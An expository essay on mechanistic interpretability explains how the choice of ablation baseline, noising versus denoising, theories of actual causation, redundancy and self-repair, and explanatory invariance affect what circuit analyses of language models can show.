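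### What each kind of baseline is good for

Researchers have never settled on one baseline. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists earlier projects that used zeros, dataset means and values from other inputs. Different baselines suit different what-if questions.

| Baseline | What-if question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component's output were zero? | Zero may be far from its usual value |
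| Mean | What if it had its average value whatever the input? | It may never take that value on a real input |
| Resampled | What if it had its value from a randomly chosen input? | The result varies with the draw |
| Matched prompt | What if it had its value from this particular other prompt? | The experiment misses whatever the two prompts share |

An activation of zero has no special meaning, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Mueller (2024) makes an exception in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* for sparse autoencoder features, whose default value is zero.

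Matched prompts let a researcher choose what to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language. But patching can't detect components that have the same activation in both runs. With prompts about which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, it will miss any component that represents only that the answer is a country. Patching that component changes nothing, just as replacing 0 with 0 in h2 changes nothing.

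Mueller and colleagues describe the choice of baseline as a trade-off. With matched prompts, researchers find few irrelevant components but miss many relevant ones. With zero or mean ablation, they miss fewer but also pick up components that have little to do with the question. For example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make a model less likely to choose "is" over "are", but researchers learn little from this about how the model handles grammatical agreement in general.

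Optimal ablation is an attempt at a less arbitrary baseline. It replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds this constant by starting from the component's mean and adjusting it by gradient descent to minimise the model's loss on the task. Li and Janson, who proposed the method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), compared it with other baselines on the indirect-object task. The circuits they found had a loss of 0.18 with optimal constants, 0.26 with means and 1.78 with resampled values. But the optimal constant depends on how we measure damage. In the two-unit network, the best constant for h2 over all four inputs is 0.25 if we minimise the squared error in y, and 0 if we minimise the absolute error.

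### Noising and denoising

A researcher with two matched prompts also has to decide which run receives the patch. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, and noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. The clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour if denoising restores it, and necessary to maintain the behaviour if noising destroys it.

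The two can give opposite results. Suppose a component C depends on A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C is on if A *and* B are on | C switches off | No effect |
| C is on if A *or* B is on | No effect | C switches on |

Noising detects both inputs to an AND-like arrangement, and denoising detects neither. In an OR-like arrangement, which is how redundant components behave, denoising detects both inputs and noising detects neither. Every case compares A at 1 with A at 0, but the results differ because B stays at 1 during noising and at 0 during denoising.

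When effects are additive, noising and denoising a unit change the output by the same amount. In the two-unit network, let (1,0) be the clean input and (1,1) the corrupted one. Noising h2 lowers y from 1 to −1, and denoising it raises y from 0 to 2, so y changes by 2 in both cases.

A component can count as "sufficient" here and still depend on other components to produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Whether a component is "necessary" also depends on the corrupted prompt, since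 noising with a different one might leave the behaviour intact.

Results can also differ when one experiment patches a component and another removes it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that patching any one of several components can reverse a decision even when removing any one of them doesn't. Suppose the model chooses "yes" when its total score is positive, and two components each contribute −0.5, for a total of −1. Removing one leaves −0.5, so the answer is still "no". If each component contributes +1 on another prompt, patching in one of those values raises the total to +0.5, and the answer becomes "yes". The component looks more important under patching because patching changes its contribution from −0.5 to +1, whereas removal changes it only to 0.

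### How much published results depend on the baseline

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models and measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated each circuit, first with zeros and then with means. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward layers, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of single neurons, depending on the discovery method. One of their main conclusions also held with both baselines. With one of the two discovery methods, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and layers reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit, by an average of 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 with means.

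Li and Subramani's comparison is good evidence that some conclusions don't depend on choosing zero or the mean as the baseline. But they changed the baseline only when testing circuits they had already found, so the comparison doesn't show whether a search with a different baseline would have found the same circuits.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's importance depends on both the input and the source of the replacement value, so it is not a fixed property of the component. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to predict a later year than the one in the prompt. They got many different circuits when they varied the search settings, including the type of intervention and the way of combining scores across inputs. But they varied several settings at once, so we can't tell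 how much of the difference was due to the baseline.

However, two circuits can look different and still describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using prompts made of common or rare words. The circuits differed in their connections, but connections found with one set of words generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The study varied the words and not the baseline, but changing the baseline could produce the same kind of superficial differences.

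A baseline sometimes fails to remove the intended information. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a network that produces formulas to fit data. Resampling all of its components at once should have stopped it from producing the sine function when the data required it, but the network still did so reliably. A search for the responsible components using this baseline would therefore miss real causes. But for addition and multiplication, resampling removed the information more effectively than the alternative baseline. Patching every component at once before a search is therefore a useful way to check that the behaviour disappears.

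### Whether the findings are arbitrary

In the two-unit network, experiments with different baselines clearly answer different questions, as in the case of the railway switch. On this input, y was 1 rather than −1 because h2 was 0 rather than 1, yet setting h2 to zero changes nothing. Both results are true and repeatable, and they conflict only if we shorten them to "h2 matters" and "h2 doesn't matter". This is the natural reply to a sceptic who might conclude that claims about what a component does reflect the experimenter's choices more than the network.

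We could try to avoid the contrast by claiming only that some replacement would change the output. This claim doesn't depend on the baseline, but it is true of nearly every unit in a network, so it does little to pick out a circuit. Montminy and Russo would limit the alternatives to relevant ones, and they count the complete absence of an event as always relevant. This works for a poisoning, where the absence of the event is coffee without poison. It is much less clear what the absence of an activation would be. Zero, the mean and the value from a neutral prompt are all candidates, and they give different results in the two-unit network.

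Even if the reply is right that each result is a true answer, the question may not have been worth asking. If an activation always lies between 9 and 11, we may learn little about how its ordinary variation affects the output by setting it to 0. The reply also doesn't justify trying several baselines and publishing only the one that gave the expected circuit.

A description of a circuit is incomplete unless it states the baseline. When Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit, they replaced the outputs of the heads outside it with averages over sentences of the same form, each with three different names. A head that registers only that a name should come next would have had much the same activation in all of those sentences, so replacing its output with the average would have changed little. The circuit's 26 heads therefore help to explain why GPT-2 small writes "Mary" rather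 than "John", but not why it writes a name at all.

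## Causes of a single output when components are redundant

Wang and colleagues' circuit describes what makes GPT-2 small prefer the right name across many sentences. We might also ask what made it write "Mary" on one occasion. Philosophers distinguish general causation (what can cause events of some kind) from actual causation (what caused a particular event). In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked for 30 years.

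*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) applies the distinction between general and actual causes to AlphaGo, the network that beat human champions at Go. We can ask the general question of whether a certain formation of enemy stones typically makes AlphaGo invade, or we can look for the actual cause of a particular move by asking which stones on the board caused it.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

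The obvious test for an actual cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and researchers apply it when they ablate a component to see whether the network still produces the output. If it doesn't, the component was a cause, but the component may have been a cause even if the network still produces the output.

In the standard counterexample to the but-for test, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the test because the bottle would have broken without it, yet her throw broke the bottle. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. If both rocks hit the bottle at once, each hard enough to break it, this is overdetermination, in which several causes act together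 and each is sufficient. Neither throw then passes the but-for test, even though the throws broke the bottle.

Preemption also matters when people want to know why an institution treated them as it did. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused her. It would also have refused her if her credit had been good, because it would not have checked. By the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit caused the refusal, but clearly her gender did.

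### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015. His version keeps the but-for test but lets us hold other variables at the values they actually had. Given a structural causal model and a particular input, the fact that a set of variables X has the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

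1. X really has the values x, and the outcome really occurs.
2. For some set W of other variables and some alternative values x′, the outcome no longer occurs if we set X to x′ while holding every variable in W at its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant factors from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

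If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw was an actual cause. We cannot make the outcome depend on Billy's throw by holding any actual fact fixed. If we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, she would have got the loan if she had been a man.

A network with a backup works in the same way:

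A = x

B = max(0, x − A)

y = A + B

Let x be 1, and let the outcome be that y is at least 1.

| Intervention | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Removing A alone changes nothing, because B takes over. If we hold B at its actual value of 0, removing A lowers y to 0, so A is an actual cause. B is not, because y stays at 1 or more whatever value B could take. The answer depends on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is that y is *exactly* 1, B's being 0 is also an actual cause, since y would have been 2 if B had been active.

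For overdetermination, let y be 1 if A + B is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, with A and B both at 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves y at 1, while setting both to 0 makes y 0. Under the modified definition, the pair is therefore the actual cause, and A and B are each part of it. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each is a cause by itself, because those versions let us set other variables to values they did not actually have, and y depends on A when B is set to 0.

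Halpern sees an advantage in naming the pair as the cause, because it lets his definition distinguish two cases that the older versions don't. If a fire needs both lightning and a dropped match, each is a cause in its own right, but if either would have been enough, only the two together are. He also suggests that what we ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense. If so, the disagreement about this network is largely about how to use the word "cause".

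McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal, and suggest that work on actual causation may help. A component's total effect, measured with the rest of the network free to respond, corresponds to an empty W. Its direct effect corresponds to a W that contains every other variable. In the backup network, setting A to 0 has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −1. But a component that works only through later components has no direct effect on the output. To show that such a component was an actual cause despite a backup, a researcher may have to freeze the backup and let the other components respond.

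### A rival definition based on sufficiency

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, complains that philosophers and computer scientists keep adjusting their definitions to fit new examples. He returns to Pearl's starting idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In his sense, a set of facts is sufficient if it guarantees the effect, directly or through a chain of intermediate facts, whatever values the remaining variables take. Roughly, X = x is an actual cause if X = x and some other actual facts are together sufficient for the effect, but those other facts combined with some alternative value X = x′ would not be.

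In the overdetermination network, A = 1 guarantees that y is 1 whatever B is, while A = 0 doesn't. The same holds for B, so each is a cause on its own. In the backup network, when B = 0, A = 1 guarantees the output and A = 0 doesn't, so A is again a cause.

The two definitions disagree more seriously if we change the overdetermination network so that B copies A.

| Network | But-for test | Modified definition | Beckers's definition |
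|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup for A | Neither | A | A |
| A and B are each sufficient | Neither | A and B as a pair | A and B separately |
| As above, but B copies A | A | A | A and B separately |

In the last network, turning A off also turns B off, so A alone meets the modified definition. B alone does not meet it, and neither does the pair, because it is not minimal. B is therefore not part of any cause, although it sends y the same signal as A. Beckers takes this objection from Rosenberg and Glymour, who imagine a gang whose members all shoot a victim because their leader does so and orders them to. Under the modified definition, only the leader caused the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable.

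Language models have much the same structure, because an earlier component's output feeds both later components and the final output. Someone who wants to change the final output can ignore B, since changing B alone has no effect. But an account of how the network produced the output should surely include B, so Beckers's definition does better here.

Under both definitions, whether something counts as a cause can depend on the choice of baseline. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given none, Jane is not part of a cause under the modified definition, since changing Julie's dose alone would have saved Bob. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, both doses would have had to change to save him, so Jane is part of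 the cause. Beckers's definition also excludes Jane in the first case and includes her in the second.

We can rewrite this example as a network in which A (Jane) is 0.5, B (Julie) is 1 and the output needs a total of at least 1. A is part of a cause if B's alternative value is 0.5, but not if it is 0. Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that Jane's status should depend on Julie's options. Albantakis and colleagues consider all the alternative states at once and give each cause a strength, but their account still depends on which states count as possible.

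### Self-repair in language models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, from their indirect-object circuit and found that backup heads took over the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of this effect in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three heads changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

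McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2023 in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, ablated one layer at a time and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Some feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less after an ablation.

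In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Compensation best explained the later layers' changes for ablations at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance. Almost all of the response to those ablations came from the feed-forward layers. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing backups.

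Only some of this apparent repair is preemption, because a layer that constantly subtracts from the answer can look like a backup when another layer is removed. Suppose that B = −0.7A and y = A + B, so that y is 0.3 when A is 1. Removing A takes away both its contribution of 1 and B's −0.7, so y falls by only 0.3. B seems to have repaired 70 per cent of the damage, although no backup has switched on. A also passes the but-for test for y being above 0, since y is 0 without A.

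Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps from their usual value to the value they have on the opposite statement, and measured what later components contributed at each step. They tested 81 neurons and other directions, chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. The contributions of 68 of them changed roughly in proportion to the core, 52 of them in the opposite direction. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also changed in the opposite direction to the signal.

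A proportional response does not by itself rule out an idle backup, because B in the backup network also rises in a straight line as A falls from 1 to 0. Better evidence against an idle backup is that some components already contributed against the verdict in the intact models. One neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it contributed −2.1 in the intact model and +3.9 after the researchers pushed the core neurons far enough in the opposite direction.

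Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant. Their method ablates each candidate component twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows. In the backup network, ablating B has no effect while A is present, but lowers y from 1 to 0 once A is gone. The method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backup heads (guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1), while the best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.665. The score fell to about 0.40 when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

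The two accounts may be compatible. The backup heads have more effect after the name movers are removed, whereas a component that only opposed the name movers would have less, because it would have nothing left to oppose. But a head could weakly oppose the answer in the intact model and support it after the removal, which would fit both sets of results.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the outputs of the heads they had identified as backups to their original values, and the preference for the right name fell sharply. The modified definition requires this kind of test, with the frozen heads as W. The result is good evidence that the name movers were actual causes of the preference, even though the model can produce it without them. To apply the definition strictly, we would also have to decide how far the preference must fall before the outcome no longer occurs.

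The amount of self-repair can change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the indirect-object task increased self-repair for one of the name mover heads.

### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller argued in 2024 that redundancy biases interpretability research in a predictable way, because most researchers intervene on one component at a time. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, and either alone brings it close to its maximum response. Removing one has little effect, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. The two neurons need not have the same function. One might detect words about geography and the other words about politics, and both might help the model predict the name of a country. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions.

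Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination. In a case of preemption, a researcher who has found A can remove it and search again, and will then find B. When A and B are both active and each is sufficient, a researcher who tests one component at a time will find neither, and so has no first component to remove.

Mueller also warns against reading a circuit diagram as a chain in which every step matters to the output. In an example he borrows from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Dependence is therefore not transitive, since C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

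The backup network has the same pattern as the boulder case. B depends on A, and y depends on B, since setting B to 1 raises y to 2, yet removing A leaves y unchanged. The cases differ because A helped to produce the network's output, while the boulder did not help the hiker survive. Under the modified definition, A is an actual cause of y's being at least 1, but the boulder is not an actual cause of the hiker's survival, because the hiker survives without the boulder whatever actual facts we hold fixed.

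Halpern gives conditions that guarantee dependence is transitive, and Mueller applies them to networks. One sufficient set is that A can produce every value B can take and every causal route from A to C passes through B. Mueller thinks single neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because a layer offers many parallel routes. The whole residual stream could be a bottleneck for all these routes, but researchers find it hard to interpret as a single variable.

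Mueller's case study shows that researchers can miss earlier steps in a computation when they keep only components that affect the output. Marks and colleagues had mapped how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4". Their circuit contained a feature in the fourth layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output. He found earlier features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. Another chain led from features for commas to features for commas within lists of numbers.

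These features help explain how the model recognises a sequence. But the search also returned features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts. A circuit that kept every local dependence would be too large to understand.

Mueller therefore recommends keeping some local dependences and using varied data to filter out those that matter only for a few inputs. He wants researchers to treat each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects, unless the component between two others is a bottleneck. To find redundant causes, he suggests searching greedily over sets of components, and activating idle components as well as ablating active ones. The latter extends the idea of combining noising with denoising. He also proposes building small networks with known redundancy to test new methods.

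Mueller argues that missing a few components, even to keep the search practical, would distort the overall picture because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. He still keeps the counterfactual approach because researchers can run any intervention they like on a network, and rival theories of causation would be harder to test.

He concedes that when he wrote, researchers had found backups in large language models but had not shown simultaneous overdetermination, in which several components are active together and each is sufficient for the same effect. Several components often push in the same direction, but their contributions usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. Later experiments on self-repair concern components that respond when researchers disturb others, so they do not settle whether simultaneous overdetermination is common.

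### Computing the actual causes of a prediction

Applying the modified definition exhaustively requires trying every candidate set X and, for each X, every set W that could be held fixed. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a faster search for cases where the candidate causes are a network's inputs. The method requires a structural causal model of how the inputs affect one another, and every input must be binary.

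In one example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Changing high expenses to low reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause. Removing the negative cash flow alone doesn't change the classification, because in the example's causal model the applicant would then have unsecured exposure, which keeps the score high. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value (none) while removing the negative cash flow, the score falls below 0.5. Negative cash flow is therefore also an actual cause, though the but-for test would have missed it.

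The algorithm calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output for a whole group of combinations instead of testing them one by one. If no combination in the group changes the prediction, it discards the group. If all of them do, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group and repeats the calculation. Strobel and colleagues prove that this finds all the minimal causes. With a three-minute limit per case, it finished every test with up to 28 input variables, but a third of the tests ran out of time at 30 variables and all of them did at 34. Trying every combination worked only up to 20 variables. The size of the neural network made little difference.

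The prediction had more than one minimal cause in 68.7 per cent of the completed tests and none in 18.3 per cent. An explanation that gives only one cause would therefore often leave out others.

The researchers also trained a network to flag which households in the main US food-assistance programme should be checked for benefit errors. When they treated a household's characteristics as independent of one another, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious. That figure depends on their own model of how the characteristics are related, which they built from the programme's regulations.

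Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with sampling. They sample sets of variables to hold fixed, along with alternative values for the candidate causes, and score each candidate by how strongly the outcome depends on it, on average. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. The method can handle larger problems and continuous variables, but a limited sample may miss a dependence that appears with only a few of the sets.

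The causes that Strobel and colleagues compute are input variables, so they can identify which facts about a household led the network to flag it, but not which units inside the network were responsible. The definition applies equally to internal units, as the small networks show. But GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, far more than 28, and their activations are not yes-or-no variables.

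## Invariance, stability and explanatory depth

We may learn little about other outputs from the actual causes of one output. Researchers usually also want to know whether the relation they found would hold with other activation values, on other prompts or in a retrained model. In *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a short online post, Woodward points out that X either causes Y or doesn't, but that the relation can hold under a wider or narrower range of changes.

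### Three properties of a causal generalisation

A generalisation is invariant if it still holds when interventions change the variables that appear in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hooke's law, F = −kX, which relates a spring's restoring force F to its extension X. The law holds for moderate values of X and fails once the spring breaks, so it is invariant over a limited range.

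Stability concerns background conditions, meaning those the generalisation does not mention. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different diets, so the relation is stable across diets.

In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) define the depth of an explanation as the range of what-if questions about the outcome that we can answer with its generalisation. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws also give the time it would take if the Earth had a different mass or radius, so they explain the fall more deeply.

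All three properties appear in the two-unit network, where y = h1 − 2·h2. On the input (1,0), h2 is 0, and the rule "y = h1" holds whatever value we give h1. The rule is therefore fully invariant, but it is unstable because it fails as soon as h2 changes. The full equation is deeper because we can also use it to work out how y changes with h2. Hitchcock and Woodward think that in all interesting cases of instability, the generalisation leaves out something the outcome depends on, and we can deepen the explanation by adding it as a variable.

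Hitchcock and Woodward equate explanatory depth with the range of invariance, but the range must not have too many gaps. They suggest that a generalisation should hold for every value in some neighbourhood of the actual one. Suppose a researcher patches h1 only with the values 0, 1 and 2, which are the only ones the four inputs produce. The rule y = h1 + h1(h1 − 1)(h1 − 2) fits all three results, but it gives 0.875 when h1 is 0.5, where the true output is 0.5. Hitchcock and Woodward would not count this rule as explanatory at all.

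They also distinguish depth from scope, which is the number of systems a generalisation covers. If we join Galileo's law to Boyle's law about gases, the combined law covers more systems than either alone, but we learn nothing new about why a stone took three seconds to fall.

### What counts as background in a network

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, notes that the background changes people care about vary by field. Economists care whether new information or a change in relative costs would disrupt one of their generalisations, but not whether brain surgery would. Since people may disagree about which changes are far-fetched, he suggests judging stability relative to a stated set of changes.

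For a neural network, the set could include at least four kinds of change. The prompts can change while the task stays the same. Other activations can change, as in the backup network, where removing A lowers the output only if B stays frozen. The weights can change through further training, which in one study increased self-repair for one of GPT-2 small's name mover heads. A researcher can also train the network again from a different random seed. A mechanism may be stable under only some of these changes, so calling it stable is not very informative without specifying the range.

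Woodward remarks that a being who knew every law and every initial condition would have little use for the notion of stability. Researchers who have a network's weights are close to this position, because the full equations hold for every prompt and every activation. They still need the notion of stability because a circuit leaves out most of the network's variables.

### A lookup table and an algorithm

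Consider a network that adds two numbers modulo 4, which means that it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 4, so that 3 + 2 = 1. It represents the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the points (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), a quarter-turn apart on a circle. If the first number's point is (p1, p2) and the second's is (q1, q2), the network computes

r1 = p1·q1 − p2·q2

r2 = p1·q2 + p2·q1

These equations add the two angles. The network then scores each possible answer by the dot product of (r1, r2) with that answer's point, and outputs the highest-scoring answer. For 0 + 3, the result is (0,−1), which is the point for 3.

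A lookup table with 16 rows gives the same answer as the network on every input. It meets Woodward's minimal conditions, since it correctly predicts what happens if we change one of the inputs. But it can't be used to predict what happens if we leave the inputs at 0 and 3 and change only the point that represents the first number.

| Change to the first number's point | Lookup table | Algorithm |
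|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 (score 1) |
| Rotate it by 30° | No prediction | 3 (score 0.87, against 0.5 for 0) |
| Rotate it by 60° | No prediction | 0 (score 0.87, against 0.5 for 3) |
| Halve its distance from the centre | No prediction | 3 (score 0.5) |
| Move it to (0,0) | No prediction | All four answers tie |

We can extend the table to a point rotated by 90° by treating it as a 1 and reading off the row for 1 + 3, but only if we assume that the point's angle encodes the number, which is part of the algorithm. We can't do the same for a rotation of 30°, because no row corresponds to it.

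The algorithm is the deeper explanation only if the network works this way. Another network could give the same outputs using 16 hidden units, one for each pair of inputs, each switching on the right answer. Disabling one unit would then remove one answer and leave the other 15 intact. The lookup table would be close to a full description of this network's mechanism, and the algorithm would be a false description of it. Because the two networks give the same answers, we can tell them apart only by examining or changing what is inside them.

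Nanda and colleagues found a more elaborate version of the circular algorithm in small one-layer transformers, the type of network used for language models. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their analysis. Each network placed the inputs on several circles and added their angles on each one. The circles differed in frequency, which is the number of times the sequence of inputs winds around the circle, and the networks used between three and eight frequencies. Nanda and colleagues checked this account with ablations. Later work showed that other training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

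*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar ablation. The researchers kept only a network's strongest frequencies and counted how many it needed to recover 95 per cent of its full accuracy. It needed 6.7 with a standard training method and 9.3 with another learning rule. This is good evidence that the frequencies matter, but a different algorithm using the same frequencies would also fail without them. Rotating a number's representation and checking whether the answer shifts by the predicted amount would test more directly whether the network adds angles.

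*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts. The claim that networks trained on this task use a particular frequency is therefore unstable across seeds, while the claim that they use a few frequencies is more stable. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one at a time. It also confirms, by intervening on the weights, that accuracy depends on the frequencies. By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, this result widens the scope of the algorithmic account but does not deepen the explanation of the original transformers.

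### One altered input

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed explaining an automated decision by identifying a change to a person's data that would have reversed it. Such an explanation might tell Mr Jones, a loan applicant, that the bank would have approved him at $35,000. White and d'Avila Garcez argue that this falls short of Woodward's definition of explanation because it lacks a generalisation relating the inputs to the decision. Their method, CLEAR, supplies one by fitting a regression equation to a model's behaviour around one case. It then compares the equation's predictions with the model's outputs. In one example, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61. The user therefore learns how the output depends on the inputs and how far to trust the equation.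 White and d'Avila Garcez concede that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank's customers.

One could reply that Woodward's minimal conditions require only one alternative value, so "refused at $32,000, approved at $35,000" is already a very small generalisation. White and d'Avila Garcez partly allow for this, since they also call such statements shallow explanations at best. Hitchcock and Woodward make a similar point about physics. If we know only that the charge on a wire caused the electric field nearby, we can answer one what-if question, but with Coulomb's law we can calculate the field for any charge.

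### How circuits fare on other prompts

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how stable circuits are across prompts. They wrote variants of four tasks, including the indirect-object task, changing the complexity, grammar or subject matter. They found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three language models, then tested each circuit on the other variants. A circuit scored 1 if it matched the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it did no better than the model with the whole circuit ablated.

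Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Stability also varied by task. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence worked in both directions, compared with three of the 21 pairs for the indirect-object task.

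They also searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one found on the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from only one of the two separate circuits. The mixed circuit covers more cases without revealing a common mechanism, as does the conjunction of Galileo's and Boyle's laws.

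Comparing which connections two circuits share is less reliable than testing one circuit on the other's prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement fall into two groups that barely overlap, depending on the sentence template. But *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that rate text, shows why overlap figures need a baseline. In one test, circuits found before and after the instruction was reworded overlapped by 74.9 per cent, while circuits found on two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65 to 70 per cent. Overlap can also hide a difference, since *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a new template can leave the same component in use but change how it works.

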